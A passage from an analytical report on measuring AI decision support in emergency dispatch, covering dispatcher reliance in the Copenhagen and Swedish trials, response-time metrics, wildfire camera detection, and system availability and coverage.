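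The researchers judged the choices by a different measure, the National Early Warning Score, which hospitals and ambulance services use to estimate how ill an adult is. It gives points for vital signs outside the normal range, such as pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature, with more points for readings further from normal. A healthy adult at rest would usually score 0, and the patients in the trial averaged about 3. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or one tied for highest, on the first readings taken afterwards. The score is a useful but incomplete measure of need, because someone with a broken hip may be in agony and still have fairly normal vital signs.

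In 1,245 situations involving 2,764 patients, dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the advice and 62.5% without it, or about one more correct choice in every 17 situations. Random choice would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so the advice nearly doubled the dispatchers' margin over chance, from 6.8 percentage points to 12.6. That near doubling reflects the difficulty of the choice as much as the effect of the tool.

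Dispatchers also seemed to decide faster. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the advice and 202 seconds without. The researchers had not planned this comparison. It's also unclear whether the time saved was a benefit, because dispatchers may have settled the matter with the nurses sooner or consulted them less.

### How firm the Swedish result is

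The odds ratio for a correct choice was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). The P value was 0.047, only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Some patients had no recorded vital signs, so the researchers filled in plausible values ten times and combined the results. The filled-in values depend partly on a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. Spangler and colleagues report that changing the seed alone can change whether the result is significant, and they advise readers not to treat the P value as a pass or a fail.

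The researchers stopped the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 situations because it had to go into a doctoral thesis. This is less worrying than stopping because the results look good, but the smaller sample gave the trial less power to detect an effect.

The arms were also uneven, with 660 situations in the advice arm and 585 in the control arm. A fair random generator would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. The researchers suspect that some dispatchers assigned to the control arm tried again, hoping to see the advice. They excluded 350 comparisons in which no ambulance went out before the dispatcher compared the same patients again, including 200 from the control arm. But repeated attempts don't easily explain why the split was already 969 to 876 before any exclusions, since each new attempt had the same chance of landing in either arm.

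The published counts also imply that more situations were later excluded from the advice arm (159 of 819) than from the control arm (91 of 676) because a patient declined to take part. That is odd, because patients didn't know which arm they were in. The researchers found that the excluded patients resembled the others, so the effect on the result may be small. Lee and colleagues rated the Swedish trial at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising "some concerns".

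### Why the results may differ

| | Copenhagen | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Is this a cardiac arrest? | Which patient gets the free ambulance? |
| How the advice arrives | An alert appears during the call | The dispatcher presses a button |
| Share of advice that was right | 18% of alerts | 72% of recommendations |
| Correct without advice | 90.5% of flagged arrests | 62.5% of choices |
| Correct with advice | 93.1% | 68.3% |
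| Correct if dispatchers had always followed it | 100% | 72.2% |

Following the tool every time would have added 9.7 percentage points in Sweden and 9.5 in Copenhagen. Dispatchers in Sweden gained 5.8 of those points and dispatchers in Copenhagen gained 2.6. A larger potential gain therefore doesn't seem to explain why the Swedish tool worked. Dispatchers in Sweden were further from perfect, but their tool was often wrong too, which limited how much it could help. The 100% for Copenhagen is an artefact of the design, because the main comparison left out every arrest that the model had missed.

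The two results are closer than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest. The confidence interval for Copenhagen extends to a gain of 6.8 points, which is more than the gain measured in Sweden, and the Swedish interval starts at about zero. The alerts could have helped in Copenhagen as much as the tool helped in Sweden without producing a statistically significant result.

If the difference is real, the form of the advice is a likely reason. Swedish dispatchers asked for it when deciding which patient would get an ambulance, and following it required no extra resources because one ambulance would be sent either way. In Copenhagen, the alert interrupted dispatchers while they were questioning a caller, and acting on a false alert could send out a physician unnecessarily.

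The recommendation may also have given the dispatchers in Sweden new information, because they had not taken the calls themselves. The dispatchers in Copenhagen had already heard every word that the model used.

### Whether dispatchers distrusted the alerts

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers had not complied with the alerts and needed more confidence in the model. In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) wrote that dispatchers "rarely adequately acted" on the alerts. They suggest that dispatchers relied on their own judgement instead because many alerts were false and none came with a reason or a confidence level. Spangler and colleagues also take the Copenhagen result as a sign that such tools need to earn trust.

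This may be right, but the trial did not report any measure of trust, and Zicari and colleagues list lack of trust as a hypothesis still to be verified. The counts are not evidence of widespread refusal. Dispatchers recognised 296 of the 318 arrests for which they saw an alert, so they dismissed or overlooked at most 22 alerts (7%). That is hard to reconcile with "rarely" unless the 20 seconds between alert and recognition count as failure to act. A delay of about 20 seconds would be expected if dispatchers were repeating the questions about consciousness and breathing, as some accounts of the protocol say.

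A simpler explanation is that dispatchers were usually about to reach the same conclusion without the alert. The model relied on the caller's answers, which the dispatcher had just heard. That would account for the similar delays after visible and hidden alerts, 20 and 22 seconds. If so, training dispatchers to trust the model more would do little for most patients, and a model that detected things dispatchers miss would help more.

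False alarms may have played a part even if dispatchers judged the model correctly. Copenhagen had about 65 dispatchers, so each saw about 40 alerts during the trial, or one every 12 days, and about seven of the 40 were for real arrests. That is enough for a dispatcher to learn that most alerts are wrong, and then it is reasonable to treat them as weak hints, though it is hardly an overload. Seven real arrests also give a dispatcher very few chances to learn when the model is worth following.

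Dispatchers may also have overlooked some alerts. They had helped to design the display, and Zicari and colleagues wonder whether it should have included a sound. Receiving alerts may also have led dispatchers to listen harder for cardiac arrest in every call, which would have raised recognition in both groups and hidden the benefit. The researchers acknowledge this risk, but it was probably small, since dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all arrests during the trial and roughly three quarters before it.

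The Swedish trial is not conclusive, but it shows that dispatchers will follow a tool that is often wrong. When they could see the tool's mark on the patient with the highest risk score, they chose that patient 80.9% of the time. In the control arm, where the scores were hidden, their choice matched the tool's 54.0% of the time. Displaying the tool's choice therefore raised agreement by about 27 percentage points. Showing the model's confidence did not significantly change how often dispatchers followed it.

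The trial found no clear change in compliance over time. It estimated that the odds of compliance fell 2% each month, with a confidence interval that just included no change. A fall of that size would lower the odds by roughly 60% over the 46 months, so a gradual loss of interest remains possible.

Better records could help distinguish between these explanations. The Copenhagen system recorded whether dispatchers heeded or ignored each alert, but the published results do not report recognition separately for the two groups. After a sample of calls, a centre could also ask dispatchers whether they had seen the alert, what they already suspected and, if they dismissed the alert, why.

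### Why compliance is a poor measure of oversight

Compliance is the share of recommendations that people follow, whether or not the recommendations are right. Ranking dispatchers by compliance can therefore put the worse one first. In Copenhagen, only 18% of the cardiac arrest alerts were right. A dispatcher with perfect judgement would have had 18% compliance, and one who treated every alert as a cardiac arrest would have had 100%.

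*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and concluded that neither trust ratings nor how often people agree with the advice shows whether they rely on it when they should. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Most of the experiments tested members of the public or online workers rather than specialists, so the results may not carry over to dispatchers, but these definitions still apply.

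Two measures capture these errors directly:

share of right advice accepted = right recommendations followed ÷ all right recommendations

share of wrong advice rejected = wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers often measure the two separately. An invented example shows why a centre should too. Suppose that in each of two centres, software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong.

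| | Centre A | Centre B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 760 | 640 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 40 | 160 |
| Compliance | 80% | 80% |
| Right advice accepted | 95% | 80% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 80% | 20% |

Compliance is the same in Centres A and B, but reviewers in Centre A catch most of the errors, while those in Centre B follow right and wrong advice equally often. Review in Centre B is therefore no better than rejecting one recommendation in five at random.

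The Swedish paper does not give these two shares, but its figures set a limit on how much wrong advice dispatchers corrected. The tool's choice was correct in 72.2% of situations and wrong in 27.8%. The dispatchers' final choices were correct in 68.3%, and they overrode the tool in 19.1%. Let *g* be the share of situations in which an override turned a wrong choice into a right one, and *b* the share in which it turned a right choice into a wrong one. Then

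*b* − *g* = 72.2 − 68.3 = 3.9 and *b* + *g* ≤ 19.1,

so *g* can be at most (19.1 − 3.9) ÷ 2 = 7.6. Dispatchers therefore corrected at most 7.6 of the 27.8 points of wrong advice, or about 27%. Their overrides also did more harm than good overall, at least as the National Early Warning Score measures it. Some of the "wrong" overrides may have been sensible decisions to help a patient whose need did not show in the vital signs.

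Even these shares do not show whether the advice changed anybody's mind. A dispatcher who had already recognised the arrest "accepts" a correct alert without needing it. Researchers deal with this by recording the person's own decision first, then showing the advice and recording the final decision. They can then look only at cases in which the person and the software disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures of this kind, which in plain words are:

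relative AI reliance = times the person switched from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ all times the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer despite wrong advice ÷ all times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

Asking dispatchers to type in a first opinion before they see the advice would delay instructions to a caller who needs to start chest compressions. Hiding the alert on some calls avoids that delay and still shows what dispatchers do without advice. In Copenhagen, dispatchers missed 9.5% of the flagged cardiac arrests when the alert was hidden and 6.9% when it was visible. If a correct alert never caused a miss, the visible alerts led dispatchers to recognise about a quarter of the arrests they would otherwise have missed. The trial was too small to rule out that the alerts had no effect.

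A centre that uses decision support every day could hide a small random share of alerts from dispatchers, but it would need to justify withholding a correct one. It can more easily compare each recommendation with what the crew found. The person making the comparison should not know what the dispatcher decided, or a hard case may look obvious in hindsight.

### If dispatchers had always followed the advice

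Both research teams also estimated what would have happened if dispatchers had always followed the alerts. In Copenhagen, dispatchers would have recognised 22 more arrests in the group with visible alerts, and would have recognised the other 296 about 20 seconds sooner. The paper's larger figure of 54 additional arrests matches these 22 plus the 32 that dispatchers missed in the control group, where they saw no alerts. If dispatchers had also acted on every false alert, they would have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each of the 54 additional arrests.

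In Sweden, the share of correct choices would have risen to 72.2%, and the odds ratio compared with the control arm would have risen from 1.28 to 1.56. The researchers decided on this analysis after the trial. Neither trial required dispatchers to follow the advice.

Such a rule could change the advice itself. The Copenhagen model processed the dispatcher's speech as well as the caller's, so a dispatcher who starts asking about breathing because of an alert can make the rest of the call sound more like a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers might also rely less on their own judgement if it no longer counted, but the estimates are based on the assumption that they would still notice arrests that triggered no alert. The model missed 15% of arrests, leaving only the dispatcher to recognise them.

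Zicari and colleagues raise the case for requiring dispatchers to act on the model's alerts. Because the model is more sensitive than the dispatchers, they argue, letting them ignore its alerts can be expected to lead to more deaths. That holds if the extra ambulances are available. When ambulances are short, sending 28 for each additional arrest would leave some other patients waiting, and neither trial measured what happened to those patients.

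## Measuring timeliness

To judge whether advice is timely, a service has to measure each stage of its response separately, because a faster stage doesn't help the patient if the next one takes up the time saved.

### The stages of a response

Some time passes before anyone reports an emergency, and more passes while the phone rings. The call-taker then has to recognise the problem, and the dispatcher has to send a crew. The crew needs time to set off, which fire services call turnout, and then time to travel.

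Two American bodies set targets for these stages. The National Emergency Number Association (NENA) covers answering. Its main target is to answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds, according to NENA's *New Call-Processing Standard Now Available*. Under the rule quoted in Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*, answering time runs from the call's arrival at the centre until the caller and call-taker can talk, and the centre should check its results at least monthly. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) covers the later stages in its standard NFPA 1710. City of Toronto's *NFPA Time Target Definitions*, the City of Caldwell and the firefighters' union IAFF (2022) summarise this standard.

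| Stage | American target |
|---|---|
| Event to report | None |
| Ringing to answer | 15 seconds for 90% of calls, 20 seconds for 95% |
| Answer to recognition, and recognition to dispatch | 64 seconds for 90% of calls, 106 seconds for 95% |
| Dispatch to departure | 60 seconds for medical calls, 80 seconds for fires |
| Travel | 4 minutes for the first crew |

Recognition has no target of its own, although most of the software described so far is meant to speed it up. NFPA has since moved the 1710 text into a larger standard, NFPA 1750 (*Standard for the Organization and Deployment of Fire Suppression Operations*, 2025), so centres should check these figures against the new standard.

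The targets are conventions with little evidence behind them. NFPA Journal (2023) acknowledged that few centres seem able to meet the required times and that no scientific evidence shows these exact times to be vital. It also described a study of 1.2 million call records, in which centres that followed a standard took an average of 1 minute 18 seconds to process a call, while those that did not took nearly 7 minutes. The difference may mean that targets help, or that well-run centres are more likely to adopt them.

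Software that analyzes call audio, such as a cardiac arrest alert, can't help until someone answers the call. The Los Angeles police answered 2,400,789 of the 2,948,076 emergency calls they received in 2024, or 81% (LAPD, 2026), so such software could not have helped with the other 19%.

### When the English clock starts

England sets a different target time for the whole response in each category of urgency. Category 1 covers life-threatening emergencies, and category 2 covers other serious ones. The table compares the targets with July 2026 results from NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026), in hours, minutes and seconds.

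| Category | Target mean | Actual mean | Target 90th percentile | Actual 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:07:00 | 0:08:00 | 0:15:00 | 0:14:23 |
| 2 | 0:18:00 | 0:29:49 | 0:40:00 | 1:00:39 |
| 3 | None | 1:51:27 | 2:00:00 | 4:19:33 |
| 4 | None | 2:24:42 | 3:00:00 | 5:36:41 |

Smyth (2026), a health minister, restated the 18-minute standard for category 2 calls in *Ambulance Services*, an answer to Parliament. In practice, services work to an easier standard. *Response time targets*, from SECAmb, the ambulance service for south-east England, gives a temporary target of a 30-minute mean.

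The clock for these times can start after the call connects. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017), a letter from Sir Bruce Keogh, then national medical director, to the health secretary, sets out the rules. The clock starts at the earliest of three events: the call-taker identifies the problem, an ambulance is dispatched, or a time limit runs out. The limit is 30 seconds after the call connects for category 1 and 240 seconds for the other categories.

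This rule can hide the benefit of faster recognition. Suppose software helps a call-taker identify a category 2 problem after 90 seconds instead of 150, and the ambulance arrives a minute sooner. The clock also starts a minute sooner, so the official response time is unchanged. If no ambulance is free and the patient waits as long as before, the official time is a minute longer. A centre that wants to know whether advice helps should time every call from connection.

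Measured response times also depend on which event stops the clock. Under England's previous rules, the arrival of any vehicle stopped it. Keogh wrote that for a quarter of patients who needed hospital treatment, the vehicle that stopped the clock, often a motorbike, could not take them there. Now, if a category 2 patient needs transport, the clock stops only when the vehicle that provides it arrives.

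### Why services use both percentiles and means

The 90th percentile is the time within which a service reaches 90% of its patients. England used to require services to respond to 75% of urgent calls within 8 minutes, so a service could meet the standard no matter how long the other 25% of callers waited. NHS England's board paper *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017) proposed raising the share to 90% and adding a mean for the most urgent categories, so that every patient's wait would count towards the measure.

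The mean and the 90th percentile can give different results. In July 2026, England met its 90th percentile target for category 1 and missed its target for the mean, as it had in every month since December 2024. About nine in ten responses came within 15 minutes, but the average response time was a minute over its target. Neither figure shows how long the worst-served patients waited, and NHS England's *Ambulance Response* (2018), a review of the new system, added a count of long waits.

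Percentiles show long delays that a mean hides. At CONFIRE, a Californian dispatch centre, the most urgent medical calls in 2025 took a mean of 1 minute 15 seconds from pickup to the assignment of a crew, but one in ten took more than 2 minutes 4 seconds. CONFIRE's *911 Call-Processing Workshop* gives a weaker argument for percentiles, that nearly half of calls take longer than the mean. Its own data contradict this. A few very long calls raise the mean above the median of 1 minute 4 seconds, so fewer than half of calls exceed the mean.

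Means have an advantage over percentiles when a service times stages separately, because only the means of the stages add up to the figure for the whole. For CONFIRE's fire calls in December 2025, the 90th percentile was 2 minutes 28 seconds from pickup until the call joined the dispatch queue, and 58 seconds from there to the first crew. The sum is 3 minutes 26 seconds, but the 90th percentile for the two stages together was about 3 minutes 15 seconds over the year. Calls that are slow in one stage are often not slow in the next. So if software cuts 30 seconds from the 90th percentile of one stage, the 90th percentile for the total time may fall by less.

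NHS England calculates its national percentiles by averaging the regional ambulance services' percentiles, weighted by each service's number of incidents. The result can differ from the true percentile for all patients in England.

### Calculating the time gained

A vendor may report that its model recognises an emergency a minute before a person does. The person still has to see the alert, check it and act. The time gained is

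*G* = *U* − (*D* + *C* + *S* + *R* + *A*),

where *U* is the time at which people would have acted unaided. *D* is the delay until the model has the data it needs, *C* is computation, *S* is the delay in showing the result on a screen, *R* is human review and *A* is the time needed to act. *U* and *D* must run from the same moment, such as when the call-taker answers.

In this invented example, a dispatcher working alone recognises a cardiac arrest after 120 seconds and takes 15 more to send an ambulance, so *U* is 135. The model needs 55 seconds of conversation, computes for 3 and takes 2 to display an alert. The alert appears after 60 seconds, a full minute before the dispatcher would have recognised the arrest. But the dispatcher is confirming the address, notices the alert late and then asks again whether the patient is breathing. If this review takes 60 seconds, then

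*G* = 135 − (55 + 3 + 2 + 60 + 15) = 0.

A model can be 60 seconds faster without the ambulance leaving any earlier. A model's speed may also have made no difference in Copenhagen, where recognition took 1.7 minutes on average with or without visible alerts.

Suppose training cuts the review to 10 seconds. The dispatcher is now ready to send an ambulance after 85 seconds, a gain of 50. If every crew is busy until 180 seconds after the call began, however, the ambulance leaves at 180 seconds either way. If *W* is the time at which the dispatcher acts with the advice and *F* is the time at which a crew becomes free, then

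gain in departure time = max(*U*, *F*) − max(*W*, *F*).

With *F* at 180, the gain is 180 − 180 = 0. With *F* at 100, it is 135 − 100 = 35 seconds.

Such shortages are common. The Association of Ambulance Chief Executives' *National Ambulance Data* (2026) reports that in June 2026 ambulance services lost the equivalent of 150 days each day to hospital handovers that took more than 15 minutes, as if 150 ambulances stood outside hospitals around the clock. Faster recognition does not make more ambulances available, but it can still help the man who has collapsed, because his wife can start chest compressions 50 seconds sooner if the dispatcher coaches her. A centre should therefore calculate the gain separately for instructions and for the ambulance.

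CONFIRE's data give a rare indication of how much time human review adds. A dispatcher there normally checks the address, call type and recommended crew before sending anyone, but for about 62% of emergency calls, software sends the crew first and staff review the details afterwards. The 90th percentile time for this stage is 72 seconds when a dispatcher sends the crew and 9 seconds when software does. The difference includes the time dispatchers take to send the crew as well as to check the details, and the calls they handle may be harder, so the check itself may add less than a minute.

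Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had enough time after receiving AI advice evaluated it better and followed it less blindly. It is therefore safer to look for time savings in data transfer and display before cutting review time.

All of these times must come from synchronized clocks. If the alert server's clock is 20 seconds behind the dispatch system's, every alert will seem to have come 20 seconds earlier than it did. NENA has a standard for connecting a centre's equipment to one accurate time source.

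*U* is the hardest term to measure, because once a dispatcher has seen an alert, nobody can know when they would have acted without it. Agencies can estimate the average *U* by hiding some alerts at random, as both dispatch trials did with their advice. Wildfire agencies can also use 911 calls, because people often report a fire that a camera has already found.

### Cameras that watch for wildfires

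Wildfire cameras shorten the time between a fire starting and being reported. The largest set of published figures comes from ALERTCalifornia, a camera network that the University of California San Diego runs with CAL FIRE, the state fire agency. Rogers reports in *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires* that the network has 1,211 cameras, each of which turns full circle every 2 minutes and takes 12 photos. Software from DigitalPath looks for smoke and alerts a dispatch centre. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI fight wildfires?* (2023), a red box marks the suspicious patch on the screen, and staff check it.

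The sweep sets a minimum for the data delay. After smoke comes into one camera's view, the next photo is taken within 2 minutes, or 1 minute on average. The smoke may have been rising for much longer, because a camera can't see into the bottom of a canyon.

In 2024, CAL FIRE's area had 7,553 wildfires. The cameras detected 1,668 of them, including 636 before anyone had called 911. The agency's figure of 38% is the share of camera detections that came before a 911 call, and these early detections made up 8% of all wildfires.

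The figures for 2025 are higher. CAL FIRE's Phillip SeLegue said in SecurityInfoWatch's *AI camera network expands wildfire detection across California* that the system had alerted the agency to 3,600 fires, more than half of them before any 911 report. The article appears to be based on promotional material; Security Today's *AI Camera Network Boosts Early California Wildfire Detection* (2026), which covers the same story, names Axis Communications as the camera supplier. Without the total number of fires, it is unclear how much of the rise came from better detection rather than a busier year or a different way of counting. CAL FIRE also has a stake in the network's success, having put at least $24 million into it between 2019 and 2024.

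These counts treat a camera that beats the first call by 30 seconds the same as one that beats it by an hour. Most published lead times describe single cases. Climate Central describes a fire near Fresno that a camera spotted 20 minutes before the first call. Microsoft, whose AI for Good Lab helped improve the software, claims detection "as early as 2.5 hours" before the first call. Microsoft's figure is a vendor's best case, and neither figure indicates a typical lead.

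A camera's lead over the first call can also differ from the time gained, because staff need time to act on either report. Suppose staff take 4 minutes after the Fresno alert to confirm the fire and send engines, and would have taken 2 minutes to handle a phone report, the average at CONFIRE for fires outside buildings. With the alert's 20-minute lead, the engines would leave 20 + 2 − 4 = 18 minutes sooner. If the camera had been only 1 minute ahead of the caller, the phone report would have sent engines sooner, but the fire would still count as one that the camera "detected before 911".

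SeLegue told Climate Central that CAL FIRE trusts the system enough to start the process of sending crews when an alert arrives. If staff check the image while crews get ready, review and action overlap, so adding *R* to *A* overstates the delay.

Some of the most valuable detections have no measurable lead because nobody called 911. At 2:33 one July morning, a camera raised an alert about an unreported fire near Auburn, and crews put it out before it spread beyond a patch 30 feet square. Without the alert, the fire might have burned until dawn and grown large, or gone out by itself. An agency that reports a median lead should count such fires separately, because leaving them out could bias the result either way.

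The benefit depends heavily on place and time of day. Brian York of CAL FIRE says it is greatest in rural areas at night, when most people are asleep. In the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, residents with phones reported fires almost as soon as they began. According to Kalfus, in *Calif. FD receives first wildfire notification from AI-detection camera*, Orange County's fire authority had to wait until December 2024 for its first AI alert about a vegetation fire that no caller had reported. The alert came at about 2 a.m., from a remote canyon.

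The counts for 2024 and 2025 include only real fires, so they don't show how long staff took to confirm alerts or how many were false. Dust storms and clouds can cause false alerts, and the software's developers had to train it to ignore steam from a geothermal field. CBS News reported that staff in the 2023 trial marked false alerts so that the model could learn from them.

A rough calculation shows why the missing false-alert rate matters. If each of the 1,211 cameras gave one false alert a week, CAL FIRE's 21 command centres would receive about 173 a day, or 8 each. Real fires in 2025 produced about 10 alerts a day across the state, so about 17 in every 18 alerts would be false. Yet because each camera takes about 60,000 photos a week, the software's specificity would still be above 99.99% per photo. A vendor could truthfully quote that figure, but the number of false alerts per centre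 per day would be far more useful to a fire chief.

### Early alerts and certain alerts

Software can usually give an earlier alert if it requires less evidence. A wildfire system could raise an alert after a single suspicious photo instead of waiting 2 minutes for the next sweep, by which time a puff of dust may have blown away. A cardiac arrest model could use a lower probability threshold or fewer of the caller's words. Each of these changes saves time but causes more false alerts.

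How early a system should alert depends on what a false alert triggers. If an operator only has to spend 10 seconds looking at a photo, an early alert is usually worth having. If the alert sends a crew, waiting may be better, even for patients. Under England's old rules, staff had 60 seconds to decide what to send before the response-time clock started, whether or not they had decided. Keogh wrote that services often sent several vehicles to one patient and recalled one in four ambulances before it arrived.

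NHS England then tested a window of up to 240 seconds for all but the most urgent calls. Its board paper reported that responses to the most urgent calls did not slow down, and that national adoption would free up a vehicle 10,000 times a week. The 10,000 figure is an estimate from a body seeking approval for its own programme, although Sheffield University evaluated the pilots. The scheme also kept a fast route for patients who could not wait, by asking three questions at the start of the call to identify likely cardiac arrests. Decision support could work the same way, with a low threshold for cardiac arrest and a higher one for conditions where a minute's delay matters less.

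### Reporting accuracy at fixed times

A single accuracy figure for the whole call hides this trade-off. For example, the Copenhagen model's sensitivity of 85% doesn't show how many arrests it had flagged after one minute. A centre can measure this by replaying recorded calls and counting the alerts raised by fixed times. The table gives these counts for the earlier example of 10,000 invented calls with 100 cardiac arrests, and includes a version of the software with a lower threshold.

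| Time since answer | Arrests recognised by dispatchers alone | Arrests flagged, original threshold | False alerts, original threshold | Arrests flagged, lower threshold | False alerts, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10 | 24 | 40 | 45 | 300 |
| 60 seconds | 45 | 52 | 96 | 70 | 520 |
| 90 seconds | 65 | 68 | 140 | 82 | 700 |
| End of call | 78 | 80 | 198 | 90 | 900 |

After 30 seconds of the call, the original software has found 24 arrests and the dispatchers 10. By the end of the call, the totals are 80 and 78, so comparing only the final totals misses most of the software's early lead. Whether that lead helps anyone depends on the review and action that follow.

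The lower threshold flags 70 arrests within 60 seconds, about as many as the original does within 90. The centre would gain roughly 30 seconds on those calls but receive 380 more false alerts (520 instead of 140). At 60 seconds, the positive predictive value is 35% with the original threshold and 12% with the lower one.

The percentages are comparable only if the denominator in every row is all 100 arrests, including those in calls that ended early or that the software failed to transcribe. If a centre drops calls shorter than 90 seconds from the 90-second row, it will be measuring the software only on longer calls, which may be harder. An alert that arrives after 70 seconds counts as a miss in the 60-second row. A false alert that the software later withdraws still counts, because the dispatcher has already seen it. Patients who collapse during the call need a separate row timed from the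 collapse, since software can't recognise a cardiac arrest before it happens.

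## Measuring availability

An alert that would have come a minute early is worth nothing if the server is down. Availability depends on how often a system fails and how long each failure lasts:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to repair).

The time between failures here includes only the hours when the system works. A system that runs for an average of 999 hours and then takes 1 hour to repair has an availability of 99.9%. That allows about 8.8 hours of downtime in a year of 8,760 hours, while 99.999% allows 5.3 minutes.

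A vendor's availability figure may cover only one component. A cardiac arrest alert might need an audio link, a speech recogniser, a model and the dispatcher's display to all work at once. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the alert is available 99.6% of the time (0.999^4), so it is down for about 35 hours a year.

Repair time starts when the system fails, even if nobody notices. A system that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and needs an hour's work to fix has an availability of 99.9% if engineers learn of each failure at once. If they take 13 hours to notice, its availability is 98.6%, with about 121 hours of downtime a year. A centre that measures repair time from when somebody reports the fault will record 99.9% in both cases.

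The percentage also weights every hour equally. A system with 99.9% availability would miss about 0.5% of the year's calls if all 8.8 hours of its downtime fell during a storm, with calls arriving at five times their average rate.

### Why coverage matters more than uptime

A system can run all year and still give no advice on many calls. Coverage measures this directly:

coverage = eligible calls with usable advice in time ÷ all eligible calls.

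When an alert system raises no alert, that can count as advice. A call is therefore covered if the software processed it in time, whether or not it raised an alert. Whether the system was right not to raise one is a question of accuracy.

The figures below are invented and describe a system with 99.9% availability and 10,000 eligible calls. Each call is counted once, under the first problem that prevented advice.

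| Why there was no usable advice | Calls |
|---|---|
| System down | 10 |
| Unsupported language | 600 |
| Incomplete form | 240 |
| Slow network, so the advice came too late | 150 |
| Surge in demand, so the software skipped the call | 100 |
| Total | 1,100 |

Coverage is 89%, and downtime accounts for less than 1% of the gaps. A vendor could raise coverage to about 95% by counting only calls in supported languages as eligible, so the centre should define an eligible call before it sees any results. Coverage does not measure how well the software works in the languages it supports.

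Missing information can be hard to spot. *FireOPS* (Wallner, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) describes an alerting and mapping platform that volunteer firefighters built in the Austrian district of Perg, and analyses the district's dispatch records from a flood in September 2024. Only 262 of 375 vehicle dispatches had an arrival time. Crews had to record arrivals by sending a status code from the vehicle, but this routine was new and they were busy. Every dispatch had a departure time, but 373 of these were identical to the dispatch time, which the records system had evidently copied. Software that checked only for empty fields would have accepted the copied times as real.

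Surges cause failures when people most need help. Firefighters told Wallner and colleagues that the provincial server feed degrades when the whole region is busy. In EENA's *Operational challenges of large-scale emergency call systems* (2026), Fahri Gürcan, a technical specialist in Turkey's 112 system, writes that background noise, panic and language barriers also leave call-takers with poor information. He gives no figures and has founded an AI venture.

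### Calls the Copenhagen model did not process

The Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts shows how much downtime can matter. The city's emergency medical service received 226,130 calls during the trial, and the model processed 74.7% of them. Its sensitivity of 85.0% applies only to those calls. Across all calls, the share of cardiac arrests it flagged was therefore about

0.747 × 0.850 = 0.635, or 63.5%.

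Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of cardiac arrests. The model recognised 85.0% of those in the calls it processed, but it was not always running, so over the whole period it would have found fewer than the dispatchers did. To match them, it would have needed to process at least 91% (77.5 ÷ 85.0) of the calls about cardiac arrests.

The processed calls included 1,110 arrests. At the same rate, the unprocessed calls would have included about 375 more. Of these roughly 1,485 arrests, the model flagged about 944, missed about 166 in calls it processed, and did not process the other 375. If it had processed those, it would have flagged about 319, so downtime prevented nearly twice as many alerts as the model's errors did.

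All of this assumes that downtime was unrelated to the type of call. Blomberg and colleagues report that it affected cardiac arrests and other calls equally and was spread randomly across the day. They also attribute it to a server that was too small, which would probably fail mostly during busy periods. If those periods brought many calls about drunkenness and few about cardiac arrests, the model would have missed fewer arrests than estimated here. The comparison also assumes that dispatchers did equally well on the calls the model didn't process, because their 77.5% comes from the processed calls too.

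Copenhagen's dispatchers carried on as usual when the model was down, so the downtime doesn't mean the city would have been better off without it. But it did reduce the benefit the model could provide. The trial's gain of 2.6 percentage points, which may be due to chance, applied only to arrests the model flagged. Spread over all arrests, the gain is about 1.7 points.

### Failures that nobody notices

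During the trial, dispatchers could not tell whether the model was running unless it showed them an alert. That helped to keep the comparison fair, but it would be dangerous in everyday use. Based on the published figures, about 1 in 1,000 calls without an alert was a cardiac arrest when the model was running, compared with what would have been about 1 in 150 when it was down. A dispatcher who assumed that no alert meant no cardiac arrest would therefore be wrong more than six times as often during an outage.

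Waiting for alerts to stop is a slow way to discover a failure. The Copenhagen model flagged about 16 calls a day when in use. If flagged calls arrive at random at a steady rate, a gap of nearly 7 hours will occur by chance 1% of the time, so staff would have to wait that long to be reasonably sure that something was wrong. Monitoring processed calls is faster, because the model processed about 19 an hour and a gap of 14 minutes would be equally suspicious. Running a recorded test call every few minutes is faster still, if the call contains a simulated emergency and a person or another program checks that the alert reaches a dispatcher's screen. Checking only that the server is on would miss a broken audio link.

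An Australian telephone outage that did not involve AI shows how a failure can go unnoticed. Early on 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade on the Optus network cut off calls to Triple Zero, the national emergency number, from South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales. The outage lasted almost 14 hours. Ordinary calls still connected by another route, according to an independent review by Kerry Schott that Optus commissioned (RNZ, 2025), so most customers had no reason to complain.

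Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls and passes them to the emergency services, told a parliamentary inquiry that its systems showed no evidence of missed or failed calls during the Optus outage, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. The failed calls had never reached Telstra. A centre that monitors only incoming calls needs to know how many to expect from each network so that it can tell an outage from a quiet period.

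Optus's first estimate of the number of calls affected was far too low. James Chisholm, a deputy secretary in the communications department, told senators in his *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* that Optus reported the problem at 2:45 p.m. and seven minutes later said that it was over and had affected up to 10 calls. According to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*, Schott found that about 75% of more than 600 emergency calls, or at least 450, had failed. Chisholm's figure of over 600 blocked calls seems to have included some that got through. The outage was also linked to deaths, initially four and then three in Chisholm's statement.

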